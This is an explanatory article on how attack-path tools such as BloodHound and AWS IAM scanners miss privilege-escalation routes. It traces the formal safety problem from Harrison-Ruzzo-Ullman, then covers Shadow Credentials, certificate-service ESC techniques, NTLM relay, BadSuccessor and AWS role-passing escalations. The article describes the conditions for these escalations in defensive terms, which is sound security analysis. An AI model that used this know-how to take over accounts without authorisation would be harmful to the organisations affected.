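Computer scientists were studying how permissions spread forty years before BloodHound appeared. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The table can change only through a finite list of commands. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, subjects or objects. One example command lets a file's owner give anyone the right to read it.

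They then asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not already contain it. If so, the right can leak; otherwise, the system is safe for that right. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

The proof models a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a system of permissions. Subjects represent the cells of the machine's memory tape, rights record what each cell contains, and commands carry out the machine's moves. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will. The proof relies on commands that create new subjects, since these give the machine unlimited memory. Without them, an algorithm can always determine whether the right leaks, though it may take impractically long.

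BloodHound searches a finite, fixed graph, so its answer is exact for that graph. It can even prove that no path exists, by listing every node it reached and checking that no edge leads out of that set. But the check covers only edges in the graph, and BloodHound can miss a path because an unmodeled edge may lead out of the set.

Harrison and colleagues could ignore this problem because their definition of a system includes its list of commands. For the systems where an algorithm can answer their question, it is given every rule by which rights can change. If the list omits a command that works in the real system, the algorithm can run correctly and still give the wrong answer.

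Tripunitara and Li give an example of this in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file, but nobody, including Alice, has the right to read it. The system has six commands, and only one of them can give someone the right to read a file. To use it, a subject must both own the file and already be able to read it. Since nobody starts with the right to read, nobody can ever get it, and the system is safe for that right.

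Now suppose the real system also has the command from the 1976 paper that lets owners give anyone the right to read their files. Alice can use it to give herself that right. The proof of safety was correct, but it covered only the other six commands.

The more recent *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies an access control standard that represents permissions as a graph, with commands that can add or remove edges. It shows that deciding safety is still computationally hard even when each command makes only one change. Part of the difficulty is that some edges can't exist together. For example, a company might not allow the same person to prepare and authorize paychecks, so a path that needs both roles would not work. Like the earlier work, the paper assumes that the algorithm receives the commands as part of the model.

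The take-grant model shows that a fast algorithm doesn't solve the problem either. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder published an efficient method for answering the safety question in a specific system in 1976, the same year as the general impossibility result. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes the underlying model, in which subjects and objects are nodes and edges carry rights. A subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that node has, and one with the "grant" right can pass its own rights to the node. Two other rules let subjects create nodes and give up rights. With only these four rules, an algorithm can determine whether one node could ever gain a given right over another, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

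Bishop calls a model safe if its rules don't allow a forbidden transfer, and a system secure only if it correctly implements a safe model. An empty BloodHound result is closer to a claim of safety than of security, because it concerns a graph built from the catalog's rules. It doesn't show whether the real directory follows only those rules.

The take-grant model had to be extended for a similar reason. Its original rules cover transfers of rights, but information can also move without a transfer of rights. Suppose Ana can read Ben's files and Ben can read a secret document, but neither has any "take" or "grant" rights. Under the original rules, Ana can never gain the right to read the document. That answer is correct, but Ana could still learn what the document says if Ben copied it into a file she reads. Bishop and Snyder added rules for such flows of information, and under one of them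 the model shows a path from the document to Ana, with the same permissions in the graph as before.

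## How have newly published techniques exposed missed paths in Active Directory?

BloodHound's catalog of edge types has grown much as the take-grant rules did. According to SpecterOps (2025), it had a few in 2016 and more than 130 by 2025, including those for Microsoft's cloud. Many of the additions describe permissions and settings that companies had been using for years. A company could therefore install a new version of BloodHound and, without changing its directory, see paths to its administrators that the old version had not reported.

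### Permissions over accounts and groups

The first version of BloodHound ignored access control lists. If a help-desk group could reset a domain administrator's password, BloodHound drew no edge between the group and the administrator.

*BloodHound 1.3* (Robbins, 2017) introduced seven edge types for permissions over Active Directory objects, which earlier versions had no edges for. Five cover the rights to reset a user's password, add members to a group, change an object's attributes, take ownership of an object and rewrite its access control list. The other two cover broader rights that include several of these. Robbins gives an example from a real network, where a user with few privileges could gain control of the Domain Admins group through a chain of such permissions. In *Here Be Dragons*, a conference talk from the same year, Robbins described the number of paths the new edges added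 as immense.

Both the permissions and the idea of searching them already existed. Robbins credits Emmanuel Gras and Lucas Bouillot, who in 2014 used a graph of directory permissions to work out who could become a domain administrator.

The 2017 edges did not cover group policy or organizational units, which are containers for accounts and computers. Later releases added this coverage in stages. A sample query in SpecterOps' *BloodHound 2.1* (2019) lists 18 edge types, including some for containers and group policy. SpecterOps' *Introducing BloodHound 3.0* (2020) says the developers realized that a principal with full control of an organizational unit can give itself control of the accounts inside, because they inherit permissions from the unit. According to SpecterOps, Active Directory sites were added to the graph in October 2026. Sites group computers by network location and can also have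 group policies attached.

Some edge types were in the catalog but did not work properly. In 2019 the developers concluded that parts of SharpHound's code for reading access control lists were wrong or incomplete, and SpecterOps rewrote all of that code. Until then, BloodHound could miss a path even when it had a rule for every step. SharpHound also failed to collect the permission that lets users add only themselves to a group. Robbins (2022), in *Introducing BloodHound 4.1*, calls this a "blind spot" and credits an outside contributor with finding and fixing it.

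Many companies synchronize accounts between Active Directory and Entra ID, so someone with an employee's password for one can often sign in to the other. BloodHound used to show the two systems as separate graphs with no edges between them. SpecterOps has since added two edge types that link the synchronized accounts, one for each direction. "Environments with no path to Domain Admin suddenly had many," SpecterOps reports. Some paths went from one Active Directory forest through Entra ID into another forest. SpecterOps doesn't say how many environments it looked at.

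Some catalog changes remove paths instead. BloodHound's search used to follow any trust between domains, although a trust between separate forests normally lets users log in without giving them control of anything. In 2025 SpecterOps replaced the single trust edge with four narrower ones, and the search no longer follows an ordinary trust between forests.

### Shadow Credentials

In the Shadow Credentials technique, an attacker registers their own sign-in key on someone else's account. Shamir's *Shadow Credentials* (June 17, 2021) described it and credited Michael Grafnetter with demonstrating it at Black Hat Europe in 2019. Shamir thinks the demonstration attracted little notice because Grafnetter's talk was mainly about something else. The attribute that stores these keys dates from Windows Server 2016, so a directory could have been open to this technique for about three years before anyone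 described it publicly.

BloodHound added an edge for Shadow Credentials, AddKeyCredentialLink, in version 4.1 on February 9, 2022. But many of the principals that could use the technique already had edges to the same accounts. BloodHound had covered the GenericWrite permission since 2017, and a principal with that permission can change most of a user's attributes, including the one that Shadow Credentials modifies. For those principals, the technique was a new way to follow a path that BloodHound already showed, and it was less disruptive than resetting the user's password.

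The new edge matters more for a principal whose permission covers only the key attribute. Shamir mentions the accounts that Microsoft's synchronization and sign-in software use to write employees' keys to that attribute. Whoever takes over such an account can sign in as those employees. If the account had no other permission over them, BloodHound would have shown no edge from it to them before version 4.1.

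Robbins wrote that the three edge types in version 4.1 could push the number of attack paths in a database past the estimated number of particles in the universe. The number of paths can grow that large, but it exaggerates the effect on security. Suppose a route has ten stages, with two ways to complete each one, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Adding a third way at every stage raises this to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 without letting anyone reach anything new.

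### Certificate services

Active Directory Certificate Services is Microsoft's software for issuing digital certificates inside a company. A server called a certificate authority (CA) signs each certificate to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person or computer. Employees can use certificates to encrypt files, sign documents or log in without a password.

A certificate template is a set of rules for issuing one kind of certificate. It determines who may request the certificate, what they can use it for, whose name it carries, and whether anyone has to approve the request. An administrator might set up one template for smart cards and another for web servers.

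In 2021, Will Schroeder and Lee Chagolla-Christensen of SpecterOps published the paper *Certified Pre-Owned*. It describes ways to gain control of a domain through badly configured certificate services and numbers them, beginning with ESC1. Other researchers have since added to the list.

ESC1 lets an ordinary user obtain a certificate in someone else's name. SpecterOps lists nine conditions for it, and each has an ordinary explanation:

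| Condition | Why a company might have it |
| --- | --- |
| The template lets ordinary users request a certificate | Employees need certificates of their own |
| The requester can choose whose name the certificate carries | An administrator issuing smart cards has to name the people they are for |
| The certificate works for logging in | Smart cards depend on this |
| No manager has to approve the request | Approving routine requests by hand is slow |
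| No one else has to sign the request | Most employees request certificates only for themselves |
| The CA accepts requests from ordinary users | They couldn't get certificates otherwise |
| Domain controllers accept the CA's certificates for logging in | This is the default for a company's own issuing CA |
| Domain controllers trust the chain of CAs above it | This is also the default |
| The CA offers the template | Nobody can use a template until a CA offers it |

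The danger comes mainly from combining the first two conditions, that Maria can request a certificate and that the requester fills in the name. When one template meets both, along with the other seven, Maria can get a certificate in Viktor's name and log in as a domain administrator. If Active Directory filled in the name instead, she could get a certificate only for herself. If only domain administrators could make requests, they would gain nothing, because they already control the directory. The permission Maria needs is on the template, so someone checking Viktor's access control list won't find it.

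BloodHound needed several new types of node for this, including templates and CAs. SharpHound reads their settings, and BloodHound stores the relations between them as non-traversable edges. Post-processing then looks for a template T and a CA called C that meet all the conditions for the same principal p:

Enroll(p, T) ∧ Enroll(p, C) ∧ Published(T, C) ∧ Risky(T) ∧ Trusted(C)

The two Enroll terms mean that p may request certificates under the template and from the CA. Published means that the CA offers the template. Risky covers the four template settings in rows two to five of the table, and Trusted covers the two kinds of trust by domain controllers. If a suitable pair of template and CA exists, BloodHound draws a traversable edge, ADCSESC1, from p to the forest's root domain.

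All the conditions must hold for the same certificate template and certificate authority (CA). Suppose the only template with risky settings is one that Maria's CA doesn't offer. Checking each condition separately would find a risky template, a trusted CA and a user who can request certificates, but Maria would have no attack path.

Even individual conditions took research. Two attributes of a template list what its certificates can be used for, and their values can differ. SpecterOps had to test which one takes effect, and found that it depends on the template's version. A CA's permissions are also stored in two places, the directory and the CA server. Only the server's copy takes effect, so SharpHound tries to read both and uses the server's copy if it can.

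A rule for ESC1 does not cover the other certificate techniques. Anyone who controls the server that hosts a CA can usually take its private key and make certificates for any user. Administrator rights on that server were therefore a route to the whole domain even before the GoldenCert edge, released with ADCSESC1, made it visible. SpecterOps notes that many organizations don't protect these servers adequately because of a common belief that only the root CA needs the strictest protection.

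ESC13 uses issuance policies, which are labels describing the conditions under which a CA issued a certificate. A company can link such a policy to a group, and Active Directory then treats anyone who logs in with a matching certificate as a member. A principal that can request such a certificate can therefore gain the group's permissions without appearing on its membership list. SpecterOps added support for ESC13 in BloodHound 5.9.0, in May 2024, along with a SharpHound version that collects issuance policies.

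ESC14 concerns another attribute, which lists certificates an account accepts for login. In scenario A, a principal that can write to this attribute adds its own certificate and logs in as the account, with much the same effect as Shadow Credentials. SpecterOps added edges for scenario A on July 29, 2026. They cover permission to write to this attribute alone and to a larger set of attributes that includes it.

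A tool's first coverage of a technique may also be partial. SpecterOps' *2024-02-14 Release Notes (v5.6.0)* (2024) lists coverage of ESC6a, ESC9a and ESC10a, where the "a" marks one of several variations of each technique. Version 5.9.0 fixed a problem with ESC1 edges in networks with several domains. In March 2025 SpecterOps began processing permissions on the certificate authorities themselves and warned customers that this would produce additional attack paths.

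### NTLM relay

NTLM is an old Windows protocol for logging in over a network. In a relay attack, the attacker passes login messages between a computer and a server until the server accepts the login, then uses the connection as that computer without needing its password. BloodHound's relay edges cover attacks in which the attacker first makes the computer try to log in to a machine they control. An attacker with any account in the directory can do this to vulnerable Windows computers.

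The edges therefore start at Authenticated Users, a built-in group that includes practically every account. In the simplest case, the edge leads to a server where another computer has administrator rights and which doesn't require signing, a protection that blocks relayed logins. SpecterOps says this is very common at companies that use SCCM, Microsoft's software for managing many computers.

Relay edges start from nearly every account, and SpecterOps says its testers often find that some lead to Tier Zero. In such a network, an old version of BloodHound could have reported no path from Maria to a domain controller even though every account in the company had one.

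On March 6, 2025, SpecterOps released the first relay edges in version 7.1.0, covering attacks on file sharing and directory services. On March 25, it added an edge for relaying to certificate services, an attack that *Certified Pre-Owned* had described as ESC8. In April, SpecterOps (2025) removed false positives from the file-sharing edge, and users had to collect the data for it again.

### How long the edges took

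The table gives the time from a technique's publication to BloodHound's first edge for it. Release dates for 2025 come from SpecterOps' *BloodHound Release Notes*.

| Technique | Published | First edge | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource-based constrained delegation | January 28, 2019 | March 12, 2019 (version 2.1) | 6 weeks |
| Shadow Credentials, from Shamir's article | June 17, 2021 | February 9, 2022 (4.1) | Almost 8 months |
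| Shadow Credentials, from Grafnetter's talk | 2019 | February 9, 2022 (4.1) | More than 2 years |
| ESC1 | By June 17, 2021 | January 4, 2024 (5.4.0) | At least 30 months |
| ESC8 (NTLM relay to certificate services) | By June 17, 2021 | March 25, 2025 (7.2.0) | At least 45 months |
| ESC13 | By May 2024 | May 2024 (5.9.0) | Unclear |
| ESC14, scenario A | By May 1, 2024 | July 29, 2026 (9.5.1) | At least 26 months |
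| NTLM relay to file sharing and directory services | Long before 2025 | March 6, 2025 (7.1.0) | Years |

Resource-based constrained delegation, in the first row, lets a principal take over a computer by changing an attribute that determines who may act on other users' behalf on it. The dates for *Certified Pre-Owned* and ESC14 are the latest possible. Shamir called the research in *Certified Pre-Owned* recent on June 17, 2021, and SpecterOps cited an article about ESC14 on May 1, 2024. According to the 5.9.0 release notes, which don't give a date, Jonas Bülow Knudsen of SpecterOps identified ESC13.

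These delays run to the date SpecterOps first released an edge, but a particular company may not have been able to see the edge until later. ESC1 and GoldenCert, for example, began as an early access feature. In the January 2024 release, an administrator had to turn the feature on, and users had to collect new data with an updated SharpHound (SpecterOps, 2024). The feature became generally available on February 14.

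The commercial and free editions of BloodHound received the certificate and relay edges together. SpecterOps launched the commercial edition, BloodHound Enterprise, in July 2021, and until version 4.1 the two editions used collectors built from separate code. They now differ mainly in how users learn about a new path. Enterprise lists it as a finding, while users of the free edition have to run a search or query that includes the edge. For ESC1, Enterprise reports a finding whenever a principal outside Tier Zero has the edge, and it bases the severity on how much of the environment is exposed.

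### Why the edges came late

SpecterOps had known about the certificate techniques from the start because its own researchers discovered many of them. Schroeder, who co-wrote *Certified Pre-Owned*, is one of BloodHound's three creators. In February 2022 Robbins said the company hoped to add certificate attacks "as soon as possible", and the first edges for them arrived almost 23 months later.

SpecterOps attributes the delay to the difficulty of reducing so many conditions to edges that were simple to use. The developers also had to extend SharpHound to read the certificate settings. Funding may also have been a factor, since SpecterOps's January 2024 announcement listed the certificate work among the projects that a $33.5 million funding round in 2023 had "enabled or accelerated".

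The developers also wanted to avoid false positives. ESC3, another technique in the series, uses certificates that let their holder request certificates on behalf of other people. An attacker needs rights under two templates, and a CA can restrict who may make such requests, under which templates and for whom. A single restriction can involve more than two nodes, which is awkward to represent with edges. SpecterOps models part of this and asks users to check by hand whether a rule denying the request overrides the permission.

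SpecterOps decided not to draw an edge for ESC2. The technique produces a certificate with many uses, but an attacker can't use it directly to log in as somebody else, so the developers had no account or domain to draw the edge to. They acknowledge that these certificates are powerful and may enable attacks outside BloodHound's scope. Users can run a ready-made query to see who can get one, but a path search won't include ESC2 as a step.

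Relay attacks were added late for a different reason. Many security practitioners considered the problem solved or not very serious, according to *The Renaissance of NTLM Relay Attacks* (Shamir, 2025). SpecterOps added the edges partly to draw attention to the problem.

How soon a technique gets an edge probably depends as much on what the developers choose to work on first as on how difficult the technique is. Resource-based constrained delegation got an edge within six weeks, and the developers had been looking for a general way to take over computers through their access control lists. Like that technique, Scenario A of ESC14 depends mainly on permission to write to an attribute, yet its edges took more than two years. They needed new data from SharpHound, but so did many edges that arrived sooner.

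### What defenders could check in the meantime

A company that relied only on BloodHound would have missed these techniques, but other tools and checks were available. For certificate services, it could use Certify, which lists templates with risky settings, or Certipy, by the researcher Oliver Lyak. Lyak also released a modified version of BloodHound that supports certificate attacks, and SpecterOps thanked him for it when it announced its own edges.

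In his 2021 article, Shamir explained how to look for Shadow Credentials in Windows event logs and recommended checking who controlled highly privileged accounts. He also suggested adding an entry to an account's access control list that denies everyone permission to change its keys. This protects the account unless the attacker can rewrite the list or take ownership of the account. But BloodHound ignores entries that deny a permission, so a company that followed this advice might later see AddKeyCredentialLink edges that don't work.

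Microsoft had for years provided settings that protect against relay attacks. The usual advice was to turn them on everywhere, but many companies didn't because this could break older software. The new edges help them choose which computers to protect first.

### How often did the missing edges matter?

The delays show that BloodHound missed techniques its developers knew about, but whether a company had a usable path during those months depends on its own settings. BloodHound missed no ESC1 path at a company that had no certificate services, or where every certificate template failed at least one of the nine conditions.

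Schroeder said in SpecterOps' 2024 announcement that in months of research, nearly every environment with certificate services that the researchers had examined was vulnerable to domain escalation. If that is typical, the missing edges hid real paths at many companies. But the announcement was promoting a product, and it includes no numbers or explanation of how the researchers chose the environments. Schroeder's statement also covers certificate problems in general, so it doesn't show how common ESC1 was.

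In one of SpecterOps' own tests, the testers followed such a path from an ordinary employee's account. They used Certify to find a template that met the conditions for ESC1, and through it impersonated an administrator of the company's SCCM system. From there they reached the computer of an engineer who managed cloud backups, and eventually gained full control of the backup service, even though it had separate passwords and required multi-factor authentication. SpecterOps presumably chose this case because it was dramatic, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.

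Most missing edges probably did not give defenders false reassurance. SpecterOps says Active Directory graphs "almost always" contained critical attack paths even before it linked them to the cloud. Defenders of those networks had an incomplete list of problems, but the tool still showed them that they were at risk.

The best way to measure this would be to apply the newer rules to old collections from many companies and count how many principals gain their first path to Tier Zero. That could work for some edge types, but for certificate services it would fail on most collections from before 2024, because SharpHound did not yet save the settings that the new rules require.

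## How did BadSuccessor open paths in directories whose permissions had not changed?

The certificate and relay techniques had worked for years before BloodHound had edges for them. BadSuccessor, which became public in May 2025, relied on a feature that Microsoft had only introduced in Windows Server 2025. Adding one server running that version could give a help-desk employee a path to every account in the domain, even if nobody changed a permission.

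### An account that inherits privileges

Companies run databases, backup tools and other programs under service accounts. Windows Server 2025 introduced a new type, the delegated managed service account (dMSA), which can replace an older service account without anyone setting up access again.

Suppose a database runs under an old account called SqlService, whose group memberships let it read several file servers. An administrator creates a dMSA and starts migrating SqlService to it. During the migration, each machine that signs in as SqlService gains permission to use the dMSA. When the administrator completes the migration, Active Directory disables SqlService and the database signs in as the dMSA instead. The database still needs to read the file servers, so the dMSA has to inherit the old account's privileges.

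When an account logs in, a domain controller normally issues a ticket that lists the account and its groups, and other servers use the list to decide what the account may do. When a dMSA that had replaced another account logged in, the domain controller added the old account and all its groups to the ticket. The dMSA never had to join those groups, so their membership lists stayed the same.

### A link the domain controller trusted

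The domain controller read which account a dMSA had replaced from a link stored on the dMSA. Gordon (2025) believed that only domain administrators could run a real migration, but found in *BadSuccessor* that anyone who could change the dMSA's attributes could also write the link directly. The domain controller did not check whether a migration had taken place.

Whoever controlled a dMSA could therefore name a domain administrator as its predecessor and log in with that administrator's privileges, without any permission over the administrator's account. Gordon found no setting that protected an account from this, not even the one that marks it as too sensitive for others to act on its behalf. The domain controller also returned a key belonging to the named account, which an attacker could use to log in as that account. Gordon theorizes that Microsoft included the key so that a migrated service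 could still read tickets issued before the switch.

The attack could work even in a company with no dMSAs, because anyone with permission to create objects in an organizational unit could create a dMSA there. *Understanding & Mitigating BadSuccessor* (Sykora, 2025) explains that the creator of an object normally becomes its owner, and an owner can rewrite the object's access control list to give itself full control. Permission to create objects in a single organizational unit could thus lead to control of any account in the domain.

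### How common was the permission?

In 91% of the environments that Akamai examined, users outside the Domain Admins group had the permissions needed for the attack. Akamai doesn't say how many environments it examined.

*The (Near) Return of the King* (Goins, 2025) reports a similar result from SpecterOps' customers. In every environment for which the company had data, some principal outside Tier Zero could create objects in an organizational unit. This is a stricter test than Akamai's, because an account can be outside Domain Admins and still belong to Tier Zero. But Goins doesn't say how many environments there were either, and companies that buy software to find attack paths may not be typical.

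Both results describe only the permission. A working path also required a Windows Server 2025 domain controller, and the results don't show how many of these companies had one. In October 2025, Goins still considered this the requirement that companies were least likely to meet.

### When "no path" was the right answer

The attack had two requirements besides permissions. The domain needed at least one domain controller running Windows Server 2025. According to Sykora, the forest also needed a KDS root key, without which nobody can create a dMSA. An older type of managed account uses the same key, so a company could already have the key without ever having used a dMSA.

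Suppose Maria's company has stopped Viktor from logging in to PC-17, which removes her old path to him. Her group, Desktop Support, can still create objects in the Laptops organizational unit because it sets up new machines there. The forest already has a root key. The table shows Maria's access during 2025 if the company installs a new domain controller in March.

| Month | What changes | Can Maria take over Viktor's account? | Does BloodHound show a path? |
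| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Nothing; every domain controller runs an older version of Windows | No | No |
| March | The company adds a Windows Server 2025 domain controller | Yes | No |
| May | Akamai publishes the technique | Yes | No |
| August | The company installs Microsoft's patch | No | No |

The permissions and the search result are the same in every row. The result was right in January because Maria had no way to take over Viktor's account. From March until the patch, it was wrong because she could take over the account using a method that BloodHound had no rule for.

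To judge an old report of no paths, a company therefore needs to know which versions of Windows Server its domain controllers ran at the time. If one ran Windows Server 2025 and the forest had a root key, BloodHound may have missed a real path that a better catalog could have shown. If none ran Windows Server 2025, the report was not wrong about BadSuccessor at the time. The later upgrade to Windows Server 2025 created the path, so even a perfect catalog could not have found it before then.

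In Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's terms, the upgrade added a command to Maria's directory, so a proof that the old system was safe would not have covered the new one.

### What BloodHound could show

In May 2025, BloodHound apparently had no edge for permission to create objects. SpecterOps' list of edge types had none in March 2026, even among the non-traversable ones. An analyst therefore couldn't look up this permission in the graph by hand, as they could the two permissions behind DCSync. The list doesn't show whether SharpHound read the permission and discarded it or never read it.

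SpecterOps released BloodHound 7.4.0 on May 27, 2025, six days after Akamai's article. In the release notes, SpecterOps recommended that article and Sykora's guide, which came out the same day as the release and included a BloodHound query. The notes listed no new edge type or data collection for BadSuccessor. Diagrams in Sykora's guide showed an edge from an attacker to an administrator, but only to illustrate the attack.

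Sykora's query finds principals outside Tier Zero that have full control of an organizational unit, own it, can take ownership of it, or can rewrite its access control list. Each of these includes the permission to create objects or lets the principal grant itself that permission. But the query doesn't find principals that have only that permission, like the low-privilege user in Gordon's demonstration, so it would return nothing for Desktop Support.

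Even for the principals BloodHound did find, it had no edge representing the new route from an organizational unit to every account in the domain.

SpecterOps does not seem to have added such an edge since. Its documentation index from May 2026 has no page for an edge based on dMSAs or on creating objects, and its release notes through November 19, 2026 don't mention one. Goins mentions a "CreateChild edge", but the documentation lists no edge with that name. So it is unclear how SpecterOps found the permission in every customer environment. It may have counted broader permissions that BloodHound does store, such as full control.

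The release notes contain no explanation for the missing edge. One possible reason is that Microsoft patched the flaw within about three months, less time than BloodHound's developers had taken to add edges for several older techniques. After the patch, an edge for the original technique would have produced false positives in every patched domain.

### Checks in other tools

Akamai's article comes with a script that lists which principals can create dMSAs and in which organizational units, leaving out principals that have the permission by default. Sykora warns that such checks can miss containers, another type of directory object in which someone can create a dMSA.

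Netwrix added a check to a test version of PingCastle, its Active Directory scanner, on May 22, the day after Akamai's article. According to Netwrix's *New Research*, the check shows a warning only if the domain has a Windows Server 2025 domain controller. In other domains, users can find the same permissions in a table of everything administrators have delegated.

Hiding the warning prevents a false positive, but a company planning an upgrade won't see the warning until the upgrade has opened the path, so it would need to consult the table before upgrading. The check also took time to reach ordinary users. When a user asked about it on May 26, Netwrix (2025) replied that it was still only in the test version.

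Tenable, a security scanner vendor, also checks for these permissions. Its *BadSuccessor Dangerous dMSA Permissions* rates the problem as critical and recommends restricting who can create or change dMSAs even after installing the patch. A customer later asked, in Netwrix's *New Check*, for PingCastle to list every object with permission to create child objects, because they were worried about another dMSA technique published by the security company Huntress.

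Akamai's script and BloodHound complement each other. The script identifies the principals that hold the dangerous permission, and BloodHound can find who could take over those principals. If the script listed Desktop Support, for example, an analyst could search BloodHound for every path to a member of the group. Before the patch, anyone on one of those paths could have taken over the whole domain.

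### Microsoft's rating and Akamai's reply

Gordon reported the flaw to Microsoft on April 1, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it but rated its severity as moderate and decided it did not need an immediate fix. Microsoft reasoned that an attacker must already have specific permissions on a dMSA, which it considered a sign of elevated privileges. For attackers who create their own dMSA, it pointed to its existing guidance on the risks of letting people create objects. Microsoft approved Akamai's plan to publish, so the technique became public on May 21 without a patch.

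Gordon disagreed with the rating. The flaw gave anyone who could create objects in an organizational unit about as much power as someone who could run DCSync, and Gordon had found no sign that security tools or common practice treated this permission as critical.

Microsoft was right that an employee with no delegated permissions could not use the flaw. But it also assumed that people who can create objects in one organizational unit are already highly privileged, and data from Akamai and SpecterOps suggest that companies often give this permission to people who are not. Before Windows Server 2025, the permission seemed harmless because it did not let its holder impersonate an administrator. A feature Microsoft added in that release made this possible.

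Until the patch arrived, defenders could only restrict permissions. The guidance Microsoft cited describes two settings for this. One limits which attributes an object's creator can set, and the other removes owners' automatic right to rewrite an object's access control list. Sykora's tests showed that either setting alone left open a route that the other would close.

Some people suggested adding a rule at the top of the domain that denied everyone permission to create dMSAs. Sykora explains that this would often fail because Windows checks the entries set directly on an organizational unit before inherited ones. An entry on Laptops that allows Desktop Support to create objects would therefore override the denial. Sykora wrote a script that instead adds the denial to each organizational unit, but a principal that can rewrite a unit's access control list could remove the denial.

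### What the patch changed

Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2025-53779, in August 2025, less than a week after Gordon presented it at the DEF CON security conference. Gordon had expected the patch to stop people from writing the link directly (*BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)*, 2025). They still can, but when the dMSA requests a ticket, the domain controller now issues one only if the other account links back to the dMSA.

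An attacker must be able to change the target account to make that second link. In the example, Maria can still create a dMSA and name Viktor as its predecessor, but the domain controller won't give the dMSA Viktor's privileges because she can't change his account.

Gordon describes two remaining uses for the technique. An attacker who already controls the whole domain can use it to obtain accounts' keys in a way existing alarms may miss. An attacker who can change a particular account can use it to take over that account. A real migration disables the old account, but the technique works even if the account stays enabled. Gordon therefore recommends looking for enabled accounts linked to a dMSA, because such accounts should be unusual.

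The second use received little attention. According to Goins, Gordon's first article had about 158,000 impressions on Twitter and the follow-up about 15,000. Goins thinks this left security tools behind, because permission to change an account does not always let an attacker take it over. Goins compares four ways to do so:

| Technique | What it requires besides permission to change the account |
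| --- | --- |
| Shadow Credentials | Certificate services in the domain |
| ESC14, scenario A | Certificate services in the domain |
| Resource-based constrained delegation | A target registered as running a service, usually a computer |
| BadSuccessor after the patch | A Windows Server 2025 domain controller and permission to create objects in an organizational unit |

In a domain without certificate services, the first three techniques don't work on an ordinary user's account. An attacker could still make the account's password easier to guess offline, but a strong password would probably defeat this. Resetting the password requires a different permission. Goins expects the fourth technique to make takeover possible in about nine out of ten cases once Windows Server 2025 is common, though this is a rough estimate.

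An upgrade can also turn a false positive in BloodHound into a real path. In a domain without certificate services, a GenericWrite edge may not have worked against a user with a strong password. Adding a Windows Server 2025 domain controller can make it work without changing the graph's edges.

Goins quotes Gordon as saying that an attacker needs write access to only two of the target account's attributes, the ones that record its replacement. BloodHound has an edge for write access to the one attribute used by Shadow Credentials, but SpecterOps' list of edges has no equivalent for these two. If a principal can write only them, a search won't show that it can take over the account.

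## How many known AWS escalation techniques do the tools detect?

BadSuccessor arrived with a new feature in Windows Server. AWS also keeps adding services, and many of them give attackers new ways to gain another principal's permissions. Security researchers have published lists of these techniques since 2018, and several have tested how many of the listed techniques each tool finds. In almost every test, all the tools missed some known techniques. The one tool with a perfect score was tested only by its own developers.

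### The original 21

In 2018 Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs published 21 ways to escalate privileges in AWS. Each entry named a permission, or a combination of permissions, that an attacker could use, whereas most earlier articles had offered general advice. The company released a scanner with the list, and its *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* later added three more methods.

Gerben Kleijn of Bishop Fox reproduced all 21 techniques in a test account and sorted them into five categories. In 2021 Seth Art, also at Bishop Fox, created IAM Vulnerable, a set of deliberately misconfigured users and roles that anyone can install in a test account. While building it, Art added ten techniques to the original 21, which Art had believed were the only ones. Art added most of the ten after reading PMapper's source code.

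| Category | Techniques in the 2018 list | Added in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing policies or group membership | 9 | 0 |
| Passing a role to an AWS service | 6 | 4 |
| Getting credentials for another user | 3 | 0 |
| Other ways to gain a role, mostly through AWS services | 2 | 6 |
| Changing which principals a role trusts | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 10 |

Nine of the ten additions involve a service that acts under a role, and the tenth is an ordinary chain of role assumptions. None is a new way to edit policies or get a user's credentials.

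### Why new services add techniques

According to Datadog Security Labs, passing a role works in essentially the same way for virtual machines, Lambda functions, the data-processing service Glue and the AI service Bedrock. It may also work for new AWS services that run customers' code under a role.

Bedrock AgentCore, which runs AI agents, is a recent example. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* lists iam:PassRole alongside the permission to create an agent runtime. Datadog has documented an escalation technique that passes a role to AgentCore's code interpreter, and PMapper doesn't detect it.

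One service can also add several techniques. An attacker who passes a role to a new Lambda function still has to make the function run. The attacker could start it directly, connect it to an event source that triggers it, or give someone else permission to start it, and Datadog lists these as three techniques. Replacing an existing function's code is a separate technique, which doesn't require permission to pass a role because the function already has one.

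A tool that has a separate rule for each service can miss a technique that differs only slightly from one it detects. In 2021, for example, Pacu detected principals that could pass a role to Lambda, but not those that could pass one to SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service.

### Two tests on the same 31 cases

For Bishop Fox's September 2021 comparison, Art ran four tools on IAM Vulnerable, with each technique in its simplest form. The table separates the techniques Gietzen had published from those Art added.

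| Tool | Found of the 21 from 2018 | Found of the 10 added | Total of 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMapper 1.1.3 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Pacu | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| AWSPX | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Pacu, which comes from Gietzen's company, found every technique on Gietzen's 2018 list but no others. PMapper found most of the techniques Art added to the list, but it had an advantage in this test because most of them came from PMapper's own code.

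PMapper and Pacu together found 28 of the 31 cases, and the other two tools found no additional ones. All four missed the permissions to update a CloudFormation stack, add a login key to a virtual machine, and create a login link for someone else's SageMaker notebook. Each can give the attacker the permissions of a role that the service uses.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published another test of the same 31 cases on July 25, 2022. Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate* reports that PMapper 1.1.5 found 24 cases (77%), Pacu 21 (68%) and Cloudsplaining 19 (61%). PMapper found two more cases than in the earlier test, which were changing another user's password and updating a CloudFormation stack. Pacu and Cloudsplaining found the same cases as before.

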